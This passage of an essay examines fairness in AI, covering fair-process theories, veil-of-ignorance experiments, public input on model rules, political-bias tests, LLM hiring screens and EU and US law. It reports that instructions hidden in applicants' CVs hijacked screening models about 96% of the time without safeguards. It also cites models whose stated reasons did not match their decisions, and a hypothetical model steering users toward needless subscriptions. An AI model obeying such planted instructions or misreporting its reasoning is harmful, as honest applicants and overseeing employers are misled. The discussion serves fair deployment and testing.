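In 2020, two years before applying Rawls's principles to AI in bail and welfare, Gabriel argued that developers should look for fair principles, because searching for the true moral theory would not solve their problem. Suppose a developer became certain that justice means priority for the worst off. Rawls thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live, so she could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument. If she built her theory into a powerful technology anyway, she would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel asks what principles for AI people could accept while keeping their different moral and religious views.

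People might already share some principles, even if they endorse them for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and Gabriel's leading candidate for one is human rights. A religious person may support them because she believes life is sacred, and her secular neighbour because they protect citizens from the state. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things such as violence, which doesn't help a model choose 50 names. People can also agree on a principle's wording but disagree about what it means. A 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they were converging on a few principles, including "justice and fairness", but that their writers interpreted these differently.

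People could also choose principles from behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Or they could vote, though voting has a well-known difficulty. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways of breaking a tie between applicants:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Lottery | Applicant from a disadvantaged group | Applicant longest out of work |
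| Group 2 | Applicant from a disadvantaged group | Applicant longest out of work | Lottery |
| Group 3 | Applicant longest out of work | Lottery | Applicant from a disadvantaged group |

Two thirds of the voters prefer the lottery to favouring the disadvantaged group, two thirds prefer favouring that group to favouring the people longest out of work, and two thirds prefer favouring the people longest out of work to the lottery. Whichever rule wins, two thirds of the voters would have preferred one of the others. Gabriel accepts that no voting method is perfect, but thinks a vote can still make principles binding in a way that a good argument can't, because people have actually endorsed them.

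### What helpful, honest and harmless leaves out

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) use this approach to criticize two popular views of what a model should do. One is that it should follow its user's intentions. The other is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula researchers proposed in 2021. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both views are incomplete and that the usual justification for them is of the wrong kind.

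In the hiring case, if the employer wants people who will never leave early to collect a child, a model that follows the employer's intentions will mark down parents. The applicants aren't the model's users, so their intentions don't count. The formula does better, but "harmless" can't mean that nobody loses out, because 950 applicants will. Honesty can also conflict with the applicants' interests. If one of them mentioned an illness while asking the same chatbot for help with her CV, an honest answer to the employer's questions about her health would violate her privacy.

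In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling explain why adding up interests won't settle such conflicts. A person's own interests can conflict, as when what she wants is bad for her long-term health. When different people's interests conflict, weighing them may be the wrong method. If privacy is a right, for example, an employer can't override an applicant's privacy by showing that its curiosity outweighs the applicant's embarrassment.

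The chapter proposes that a model is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party over another among the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A model that steers an applicant towards a paid subscription she doesn't need favours the developer over the user. One that refuses to discuss politics with her in order to keep the public calm may favour society over the user. A developer that checked only for harmful answers would miss the second failure. But "disproportionately" is meaningless without a standard for how much each party can claim, and Gabriel and Keeling think a fair process should set that standard.

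Gabriel and Keeling also hold that developers must be able to justify a system's operation to the people it affects, whatever those people's values. This is close to the publicity requirement in Gabriel's theory of the basic structure. A developer can defend the formula by pointing out that it has worked well, and Gabriel and Keeling agree that it has. That may satisfy the developer's customers, but a rejected applicant can still ask why she should accept the rules. Principles that come out of a fair process are supposed to meet the requirement to justify the system to people like her. They can also vary with context, so a recruiting tool and a chatbot for lonely people need not follow the same rules.

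But people also disagree about processes. A majority vote can leave minorities with rules they hate, requiring consensus favours existing rules, and a survey of users leaves out the applicants. People probably disagree less about whether everyone affected should have a say than about who deserves an interview, so the proposal reduces the problem, but someone still has to design the process.

It also matters whether the people affected by the principles take part in choosing them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justification that someone works out alone and justification addressed to the people affected, who can respond. One recent proposal is to have a model anticipate their objections. This is much easier than asking them, but according to research that the paper cites, models' simulations still fall short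 of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Even if a model correctly predicted that an applicant would agree to a rule, the applicant would not yet have agreed to it.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, with 2,508 participants, that tested which rule people choose when they don't know how it will affect them. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money. Each member had their own field, and some fields had many more trees than others. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed these members were people.

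Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the rich fields, or it could help whoever had the poorest fields. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to choose before learning which field was theirs, and the others to choose afterwards.

Theorists disagree about what people should choose when they don't know which field they will get. Suppose the fields yield 10, 20, 40 and 50 trees, and the assistant can add 10 trees to each of the two poorest fields or 20 to each of the two richest. Helping the poorest raises the average from 30 to 35 and the lowest harvest from 10 to 20. Helping the richest raises the average to 40 but leaves the lowest harvest at 10. Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect the worst position, while the economist John Harsanyi expected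 them to choose the highest average, since each person is equally likely to end up in any field.

The results mostly favoured Rawls. The table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the worst off were behind the veil. For example, if 50% of people chose this without the veil, odds 2.6 times higher would mean that 72% chose it behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Increase in the odds | More likely to keep the choice later? |
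|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times | Yes |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times | Yes |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with moving figures | 2.2 times | Yes |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The last column comes from a follow-up question. After the harvest, participants learned that they would have a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. The answers are most informative for people whose original choice would now cost them money. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off, and had now drawn a rich field, kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Choices of the biggest harvest made behind the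 veil were less stable. Only 29% of the people who had made that choice kept to it when they drew a poor field, about the same as the 33% among those who had known their field. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping to their principle.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in four of the five studies. One wrote that, not knowing which field would be theirs, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. This counts against the theory that people help the worst off only because they fear being among them. But the comparison overstates the influence of fairness,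 because people gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the poorest will naturally call that choice fair.

The experiments support using the veil to counter self-interest. They provide less evidence about disagreement over values, because participants were unaware only of which field they would get. Rawls's veil also hides a person's religion and idea of a good life. In these experiments, a participant who believed that people should keep what they harvest still held that belief when choosing a principle. Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Neither combined a guaranteed minimum with a high total, which people favoured in earlier experiments by other researchers.

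### What public input has changed

A more direct method is to ask people what rules they want. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the public's list matched Anthropic's own list. The public's list emphasized objectivity, impartiality and making AI accessible to disabled people more than Anthropic's did. Researchers then trained one model on each list. The models did about equally well on language and maths, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test.

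A statement needed support across the different groups of voters to get onto the list. A proposal that put the common good above individual rights didn't have enough support, and neither did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The method is good at finding rules that nearly everyone likes, but it leaves out questions of justice that divide people, so the model's training has to settle them some other way.

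The principles that participants propose can still conflict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that developers should not train it on the principles of "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Some people will see no contradiction, because they think acceptance requires ignoring group membership, but the rules would have to make clear whether that is what they mean. The paper adds that these exercises lack safeguards comparable to the elections and judicial review that come with lawmaking, and have no good way to tell a bad-faith proposal from an unpopular but legitimate one.

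OpenAI has funded experiments with public input too. According to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, most of the teams that took part produced general principles, but it is often unclear when a model is upholding a principle or what it should do when two principles conflict. In 2025 OpenAI also compared its own rules with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the rules, OpenAI decided which changes to make, and it adopted some but not others.

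Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, try to collect principles from far more people than could meet to discuss them. Developers already pay people to choose the better of two answers, but the choice doesn't show why they made it. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The rater preferred a longer answer asking what the words mean to a short one asking the user to rephrase this in English. An algorithm might treat that choice as evidence that people like detail, but the rater wrote that the short answer seemed snarky and dismissive.

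The method therefore starts from what people wrote:

1. A language model turns each reason or statement of values into one or more general principles.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles. For the statements of values, it does this in a way meant to preserve the views of smaller groups.
3. A language model summarises each group as a single principle.
4. The researchers score the summaries and keep the best ones.

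People name different principles depending on what they are asked. Those explaining a choice between two actual answers mostly wrote about directness and correctness, while those asked in general what principles AI should follow wrote more about tone, fairness and safety. Models now rarely insult anyone's religion, so raters seldom have reason to object to it, and a list of principles based only on their choices could omit a rule against it.

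Survey participants strongly preferred the resulting list to one inferred from choices without reasons. A model trained on the preferred list did about as well on standard benchmarks, including one for bias, though its answers emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more. An algorithm produced both lists, so the survey doesn't show that people would prefer this one to a list written by a company.

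However people choose the principles, someone must apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used in training, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer, so the person rating the answers has to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges interpreting the law, but argues that raters have too much discretion and that too few people examine how they use it. Judges usually have to publish their reasons, whereas a developer could hold a well-run public vote on its principles and still leave the hard cases to raters whose names and reasons it never publishes.

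### The companies' own rules

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It lists fairness, justice and equality among many values that Claude should weigh, without ranking them, and suggests the golden rule and the veil of ignorance to help it make judgements. Businesses that build on Claude may not use it to discriminate illegally against their users. But the 1,000 applicants aren't users, so they depend on Claude's more general instructions not to harm other people, and on Anthropic's separate usage rules for high-stakes decisions.

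Anthropic compares Claude's role in political discussions to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words and keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be able to make the best case for a view in terms that people who hold it would accept. OpenAI has similar rules, called the Model Spec, under which its models should treat people equally, have no political agenda, and describe the main positions fairly when people disagree.

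Neither company wants its models to be neutral about everything. Anthropic tells Claude to state plainly what the evidence clearly shows, and OpenAI does not want its models to be neutral about whether slavery was wrong. These exceptions are sensible, since a chatbot that gave both sides of every question would misinform people, but someone has to decide which questions are still open. Philosophers disagree about whether a calibrated risk score can be unfair to black defendants, and a developer that treated either answer as settled would be taking sides.

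Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair written from opposing political sides. For example, one request might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A model isn't even-handed if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and three grudging sentences for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A Claude model did the grading, and the topics came mainly from American politics.

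OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. It checked whether the model gave political opinions as its own, covered one side better, inflamed or dismissed the user's view, or refused without good reason. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and the earlier models tested.

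Such tests can catch a model that helps one party's supporters more willingly than the other's. But they rely on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, so someone has to judge whether the two requests in a pair are alike. They also cover only what a model writes about politics. A model could describe both sides of the debate on affirmative action perfectly and still favour one group's names in every close decision when screening job applicants.

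### Unequal power

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, replies to Gabriel and Keeling that a fair process can address only one of three sources of misalignment. It helps settle whose interests count, but it doesn't ensure that training captures what people agreed on or that outsiders can check whether it does. Suppose employers and applicants agreed that a recruiting model should not penalise people for time spent caring for relatives. The developer might train it on examples in which applicants use the word "carer". The model might then go on penalising everyone who describes the same work differently, and the applicants would have no way to find out.

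LaCroix also doubts that the process itself can be entirely fair, because some participants have more power, expertise and information than others. In a public consultation on a model's rules, the developer writes the questions, knows what the model can do and trains it afterwards, while an applicant may have ten minutes to fill in a web form. As models become more general, they affect more people, but the knowledge needed to challenge a developer stays with a few organisations.

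Gabriel and Keeling could accept most of this. If power distorts a consultation, it wasn't fair by their own standard, and the developer can't use it to justify its rules. But there may be no existing process that meets the standard, so in practice the theory might reject every model on the market without helping developers choose among their imperfect options.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two reasons for letting the people affected choose a model's principles. Their decisions may turn out better, and experts who imposed their own values would be exercising illegitimate authority. But a majority can also coerce people, and they suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopoly. Competition lets someone who dislikes one model's rules use another, but it does little for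 job applicants, since the employer chooses the model that reads their files.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov reach a more pessimistic conclusion, according to a summary by MINT. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions, and argue that none of these can make a model's answers politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree about morality.

### Charges of bias as moral demands

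If developers have to justify their rules to people with different values, perhaps their critics do too. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that many accusations of algorithmic bias fail this test. Its example resembles Darnell's case. A bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, on which injustice has left the minority worse off. The argument then runs:

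1. When activists or regulators call this algorithm biased, they demand that the bank change it, stop using it in some cases or compensate people.
2. Someone who uses power or pressure to make others comply may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise, she is pushing them around instead of treating them as equals.
3. The main accounts of algorithmic bias assume an egalitarian view of justice. They also assume that any action that contributes to an unjust situation is itself wrong.
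4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.
5. So it is wrong to press such accusations on others.

In the paper's sense, a disagreement is reasonable only if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and care enough about morality. According to the paper, some vaccine mandates are not open to reasonable disagreement, because opposition to them rests on mistakes. Where reasonable disagreement remains, the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories prevails. An algorithm would therefore count as biased only if no one could reasonably deny that its use wrongfully creates or worsens unjust inequalities.

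Premise 3 describes much of the literature. Compounding injustice, relational equality and antisubordination are all contested, so someone who tells a bank that it is biased on one of these grounds owes the bank a justification beyond the statistics. The principle would probably still allow people to condemn a model that rejects Lakisha and invites Emily when their files are the same, since it is hard to think of a reasonable view of justice that permits this.

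The argument is weaker on who has to justify what to whom. The bank also exercises power, probably more than a campaigner with a petition. If Darnell can reasonably reject the rule that keeps him from buying a house, it is unclear why the bank may apply its rule while he may not press for another. Defaulting to the least demanding theory favours whoever already makes the decisions. Premise 2 may also fail its own test, because many careful philosophers reject public justification as a limit on moral demands. Under a milder version, campaigners should say which principle they are relying on and why the bank should accept it, but they remain free to protest.

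### Impartial or merely average

Neuman considers whether a language model might itself be an impartial judge. A model has no wealth, sex or nationality to forget, whereas people can't forget a lifetime of being rich or poor when an experimenter asks them to. Its training text also includes arguments from people in many different positions. A model might therefore reach impartiality by including all identities, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere", rather than by taking them away, as Rawls tried to do.

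But a model could also sound impartial for less impressive reasons. It may average the opinions in its training text, giving more weight to people who write more. Or it may have learned in later training that raters reward a calm tone, respect for every perspective and a recommendation to compromise.

Averaging people's views can produce a position that nobody holds. Suppose half the public thinks that employers should choose between two equally qualified applicants by tossing a coin, and half thinks that they should always choose the applicant from a disadvantaged group. The first view gives that applicant a 50% chance and the second gives her 100%. A model that averages the two would give her 75%, which neither view supports. In conversation, averaging produces a moderate answer that hides how much people disagree.

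Neuman suggests testing whether a model's judgements stay the same when the groups change places but the circumstances don't. If it defends a Muslim minority's right to build a mosque in a Christian town, it should also defend a Christian minority's right to build a church in a Muslim town. A model that fails this test is partial, but one that passes may still be consistently applying the outlook of one profession or culture. Neuman mentions the liberal norms of universities and technology companies, which many people share and many others do not.

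## Requirements for a deployed language model

Even if a developer chooses its principles by a fair process, the employer still has to make most of the decisions. It must decide whether to use the model on its 1,000 applications, what to tell the model to look for, and what to do for the people the model misjudges. Procedural and substantive accounts of justice often, but not always, agree about these decisions, and the law so far covers only some of them.

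### Whether to automate the decision

The broadest argument against using the model comes from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They object to systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decide about her on that basis. They found 47 likely examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and HireVue's hiring platform. They argue that such systems share seven flaws:

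- Good predictions can lead to bad decisions. A firm that hires whoever should sell the most may get staff who drive its customers away.
- Developers predict what they can measure, such as whether a flight attendant stays for a year, which may differ from how well she works.
- The training data often come from the wrong people. HireVue learns from people a company has already hired, not from everyone who applies.
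- People's futures are hard to predict. Published figures for HireVue imply that its models would rank a worse performer above a better one in roughly 19% to 32% of pairs.
- Changing an algorithm can't remove inequalities that begin outside it.
- Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves.
- People adapt to the system, for example by filling their CVs with keywords from the advertisement.

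Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, so a system without these qualities loses that justification. Wang and colleagues expect new systems to have the same flaws, because the flaws come from how anyone would build such a system. They conclude that developers and deployers should have to justify each system before using it, so that critics don't have to prove harm every time.

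For HireVue, the reported evidence is concrete for three flaws and only partial for the other four. This still seems enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer and the developer, because they have the data and the applicants don't.

The argument only partly applies to a general-purpose language model, since nobody trained it to predict who would do a job well. Using one is closer to what Wang and colleagues call automating judgment, in which a model learns from past human decisions. They say this approach inherits every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency.

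One defence of the model is that human recruiters may be worse. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They also expect less justification from private firms than from governments, and less for decisions that offer opportunities than for those that impose burdens. In the paired audit by Gao and colleagues, only one of the 13 newer models had a larger racial gap than human employers.

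Wang and colleagues also suggest simple rules and partial lotteries as alternatives to a model. Suppose again that 40 of the model's 50 picks would do the job well, compared with 30 of the 50 picked by a recruiter who reads every file. If the employer could get 38 by checking licences and drawing lots among the people who hold one, the model's advantage would fall from ten good picks to two. That may not justify the work of explaining and reviewing its decisions.

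On a procedural account, the licence check is preferable because applicants can understand it and see whether the employer followed it. On a substantive account, it is objectionable because it excludes women whom the colleges turned away. A model might find some of these women if the employer told it to look for equivalent experience. The employer could give a hundred randomly chosen applicants a short practical task, then compare how well each method identifies the capable ones and whom it misses. The employer owes applicants this comparison because it chooses the method. The state should decide in advance whether anyone may automate decisions that people can't avoid, such as detention before trial.

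### What counts as a good applicant

Procedural justice requires the employer to set its criteria before it reads the files and to control who can change those criteria. Roy and colleagues tested whether models would waive a requirement at the request of someone without the authority to ask, as a manager might do for a friend. These requests succeeded about 65% of the time without safeguards, but only about 1% with the most effective permission rules. The rules should still allow exceptions, because an authorised administrator may have good grounds for one.

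A hiring criterion can be unjust even when it is applied consistently. For example, a preference for an unbroken work history may be unjust. The employer can check each criterion by removing it and comparing the shortlists. If ignoring career gaps raises the number of women on the shortlist from 15 to 18, and the added candidates do as well on the practical task as those they replace, the employer has no good reason to count gaps.

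The harder case is a criterion, such as the licence, that predicts good work only because of an earlier injustice. Under a procedural account, the employer may require it, but Hellman's principle against compounding injustice gives the employer a reason to look for other evidence of skill. If the work would be dangerous without the training, the employer should keep the requirement and the state should open the colleges.

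The employer owes applicants a defence of each criterion, since it knows the job. The developer owes the employer information about how the model tends to handle things the instructions don't mention, such as a career gap or a tie.

### Testing before use

A language model's shortlist can change when it scores the same CVs again, so an employer that changes the names on some CVs and gets a different shortlist has not necessarily found bias. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni et al., 2026) had models score the same 572 CVs seven times, and compared each run's top five candidates for each job with the top five on average. GPT-6 Luna's lists differed from its average list in 30% of places, and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 18%, partly because of ties. Adding a name or demographic detail displaced between 4% and 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top candidates, no more than an ordinary rerun did.

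At those rates, 9 to 15 of the employer's 50 interviews would depend on which run it happened to use. The employer should therefore score each file several times and average the results. If candidates are still too close to separate, choosing among them by an announced lottery is fairer than leaving the choice to random variation in the scores that nobody knows about.

A perfectly consistent model can have other faults. Laya, which returns scores instead of text, gave the same results in every run, but adding a name or demographic detail displaced 12% to 24% of its top candidates. White and male details also had this effect, so much of it may come from adding any text.

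The employer should also test for instructions that applicants hide in their CVs, because skipping this test puts honest applicants at a disadvantage. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, hidden instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards and less than 6% of the time with the best safeguards.

A model could pass all of these tests and still penalise every career break, which would mostly harm women. The substantive test is whether the model overlooks capable people from some groups more than others, and results from the random hundred who did the practical task can help show this. If there is a gap, the employer could close it by scoring men's and women's files differently, but a paired audit would then detect unequal treatment. A better criterion would avoid that conflict, but if none exists, the employer has to choose between the principles openly and give its reasons.

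The employer must run these tests with its own instructions and job description. The developer should publish its test results for recruitment and keep each version of the model available long enough for employers to test it. The state should set minimum tests, since an employer that pays for careful testing may otherwise lose out to one that doesn't.

### Notice to applicants

Before anyone applies, the employer should say that a model will read the files, what it will look for, whether chance will play a part, and how to ask for a review or a different form of assessment. Applicants can then prepare, and someone with a disability can object before the model rejects her.

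Detailed notice can conflict with fair outcomes, because people with time and good advisers will be the first to add any phrase that raises the model's rating. Instead of keeping its criteria secret, a deployer would do better to stop rewarding phrases and publish criteria that only applicants who can do the job can meet.

To test the notice, the employer can show it to a dozen people who have never worked in recruitment and ask them what the model considers and how they would appeal. If most can't answer, the notice has failed, even if it contains every fact the law requires. The employer owes applicants the notice but needs accurate information from the developer to write it.

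### Review of rejections

An appeal to someone who can reverse the decision meets the procedural requirement, but it may do less to make outcomes fair, because confident people and those with advisers are more likely to appeal. The employer should also review a random sample of rejected files, whether or not the applicants appealed.

In the hiring case, reviewing appeals from one in twenty rejected applicants and a sample of one file in ten would together take the reviewer about 24 hours, a small part of the time needed to read every application. The objection that appeals use up the time saved is therefore weak here, though it would be strong if everyone appealed.

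The employer can test whether the reviewer is really checking the model's decisions by mixing in ten files that the model is known to have misjudged and counting how many the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who corrects none is only approving the model's decisions. The reviewer also shouldn't rely on the model's explanation, because Roy and colleagues found that the reasons given by the models they studied often didn't match the models' decisions. The employer has a duty to applicants to give the reviewer time for their files, and the developer should make it possible to rerun a file with the original version of the model.

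### Monitoring

A system that passed its tests can become unfair when the developer changes the model or different people apply. It is hard to tell from one shortlist whether this has happened. If women are 400 of the 1,000 applicants, their share of a 50-name shortlist is 20, but a random draw would include 15 or fewer about 9% of the time. If women were five short in each of ten rounds of hiring, chance would be a very poor explanation.

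The employer also has to watch who applies. If people from one district learn that the model misjudges them, they may stop applying, and the selection rates among those who still apply could look fine. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* suggests a wider set of measures, covering the fairness of outcomes, of the decision process, and of how a system treats and represents people. An employer could track each group's share of interviews, how long appeals take, and complaints about the wording of rejections.

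Procedural caution conflicts with monitoring, because the employer can't find a racial gap without recording race. The employer can reduce the risk of misuse by keeping this information from the model and the recruiters. The developer should announce changes to the model before they take effect. Only a public body, or a vendor that pools its records, can find people whom many employers reject because those employers use the same model.

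### Redress

Suppose the employer discovers that the model marked down 30 applicants because they had taken medical leave. If each lost a one-in-five chance of an interview, together they lost about six interviews. A procedural account requires the employer to reconsider all 30 applications, while a substantive account requires it to replace the lost opportunities. The employer can do both by rereading the files and adding six interviews. If it has already filled every job, reconsidering the applications would not be enough, and it should offer the applicants compensation or first consideration for the next vacancy.

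An employer that uses a language model in hiring should keep records that let it find everyone a fault affected, including people who never complained. Because the employer used the system, it should pay for the remedy first, then recover a share from the developer if the fault came from training. Applicants seldom know what went wrong, so the state needs to give someone the power to investigate and order a remedy.

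### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if these have legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting a job application. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

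Token human approval may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it. In February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, and that giving them a formula isn't enough. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in 2026.

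The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Providers, usually the developers, will have to manage risks, control data quality and document how their systems work. Deployers will have to monitor a system, keep logs, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards were late.

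A system already on the market in December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. An employer that buys a system now could use it for years without the duties ever applying. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment doesn't change the article that contains it. But the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a job applicant who invoked the right before then might well fail.

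An employer that turns a general-purpose model into a recruitment system can also take on a provider's duties. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If a developer forbids recruitment in its terms, an employer that ignores them can therefore take on a provider's duties without being owed this information.

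The amendment also lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, but it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Deployers who use such data must secure it and delete it afterwards. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain documents about a system through the market regulators.

### Workday and American law

In the United States, the main test of who is liable when software rejects a job applicant is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Livermore Vine's *Workday facing discrimination lawsuit over AI hiring software* (2024), Judge Rita Lin wrote that accepting Workday's argument would let companies escape liability by handing hiring over to third parties, including AI.

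The suit relies on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains how these claims work. Once the applicant shows the disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for its business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful practice that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refused to adopt. This gives employers a legal reason to test alternatives to screening on career gaps and other doubtful criteria.

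On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. The law can also protect applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools in California.

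Lin also allowed a disability claim to proceed. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, links her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against her as an Asian American because the court had not given permission to add it. The ruling decides only which claims can continue, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

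Federal agencies have meanwhile reduced their enforcement of disparate impact law, after President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give it low priority. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But few people who receive a short rejection have the evidence or money to do so.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring. Employers must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary, and notify applicants in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no rate that a tool must reach, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless another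 law forbids it. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that places duties on developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions. In 2025 its legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Versions of the law from 2024 or 2025 may be out of date, so employers hiring there need to check the current text and start date.

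### Developers' usage rules

Developers also restrict high-stakes uses by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment without human review. Anthropic's policy classifies hiring as a high-risk use and requires review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI is involved. In the September 2025 version, these requirements apply only to consumer-facing uses, so they may not cover an employer's internal screening.

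A developer's usage rules can take effect faster than legislation, and the developer can enforce them by withdrawing access. But a rejected job applicant has no contract with the developer and usually doesn't know which model the employer used. A rule that requires "human review" without saying what the review must include allows someone to approve 950 rejections in an hour.

### Duties at each step

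| Step | Main demand | Who owes it | Legal duties as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate | Show that the model does better than simple rules as well as recruiters | Employer | EU: limits on decisions by software alone |
| Criteria | Defend each criterion and its effects | Employer; the state for access to training | US: a criterion with a disparate impact must be job-related and necessary |
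| Testing | Repeat runs, compare paired files and look for capable people the model rejects | Employer and developer | New York City: bias audit. EU: high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Notice | Tell applicants what the model does and how to object | Employer, with the developer's information | New York City: advance notice. EU: information about fully automated decisions |
| Review | Give a person time and authority to reverse decisions | Employer | EU: human intervention in many fully automated decisions |
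| Monitoring | Track applicants, selections and appeals over time | Employer and developer; the state across employers | EU: high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Redress | Find everyone affected and replace what they lost | Employer; the developer for its own faults | EU and US: claims under discrimination law. EU: compensation for data protection breaches |

### What changes for the public chatbot

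When someone asks the same model about medicines or tenancy law, no employer is involved, so the developer owes her most of what the employer owed the applicants. The developer has to test whether the model answers equally accurately when people write in different dialects or languages, and whether it recognises when a difference between groups matters. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

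Review and redress are harder to provide. A user can challenge an answer in the conversation, but she may not know it is wrong, and she receives no rejection that she could appeal. The developer should give people an easy way to report errors, and should correct the model for everyone when a report reveals a pattern. To check whether the model discourages some qualified people from applying for jobs, the developer can give it the same qualifications in different dialects and compare how often it advises people to apply.
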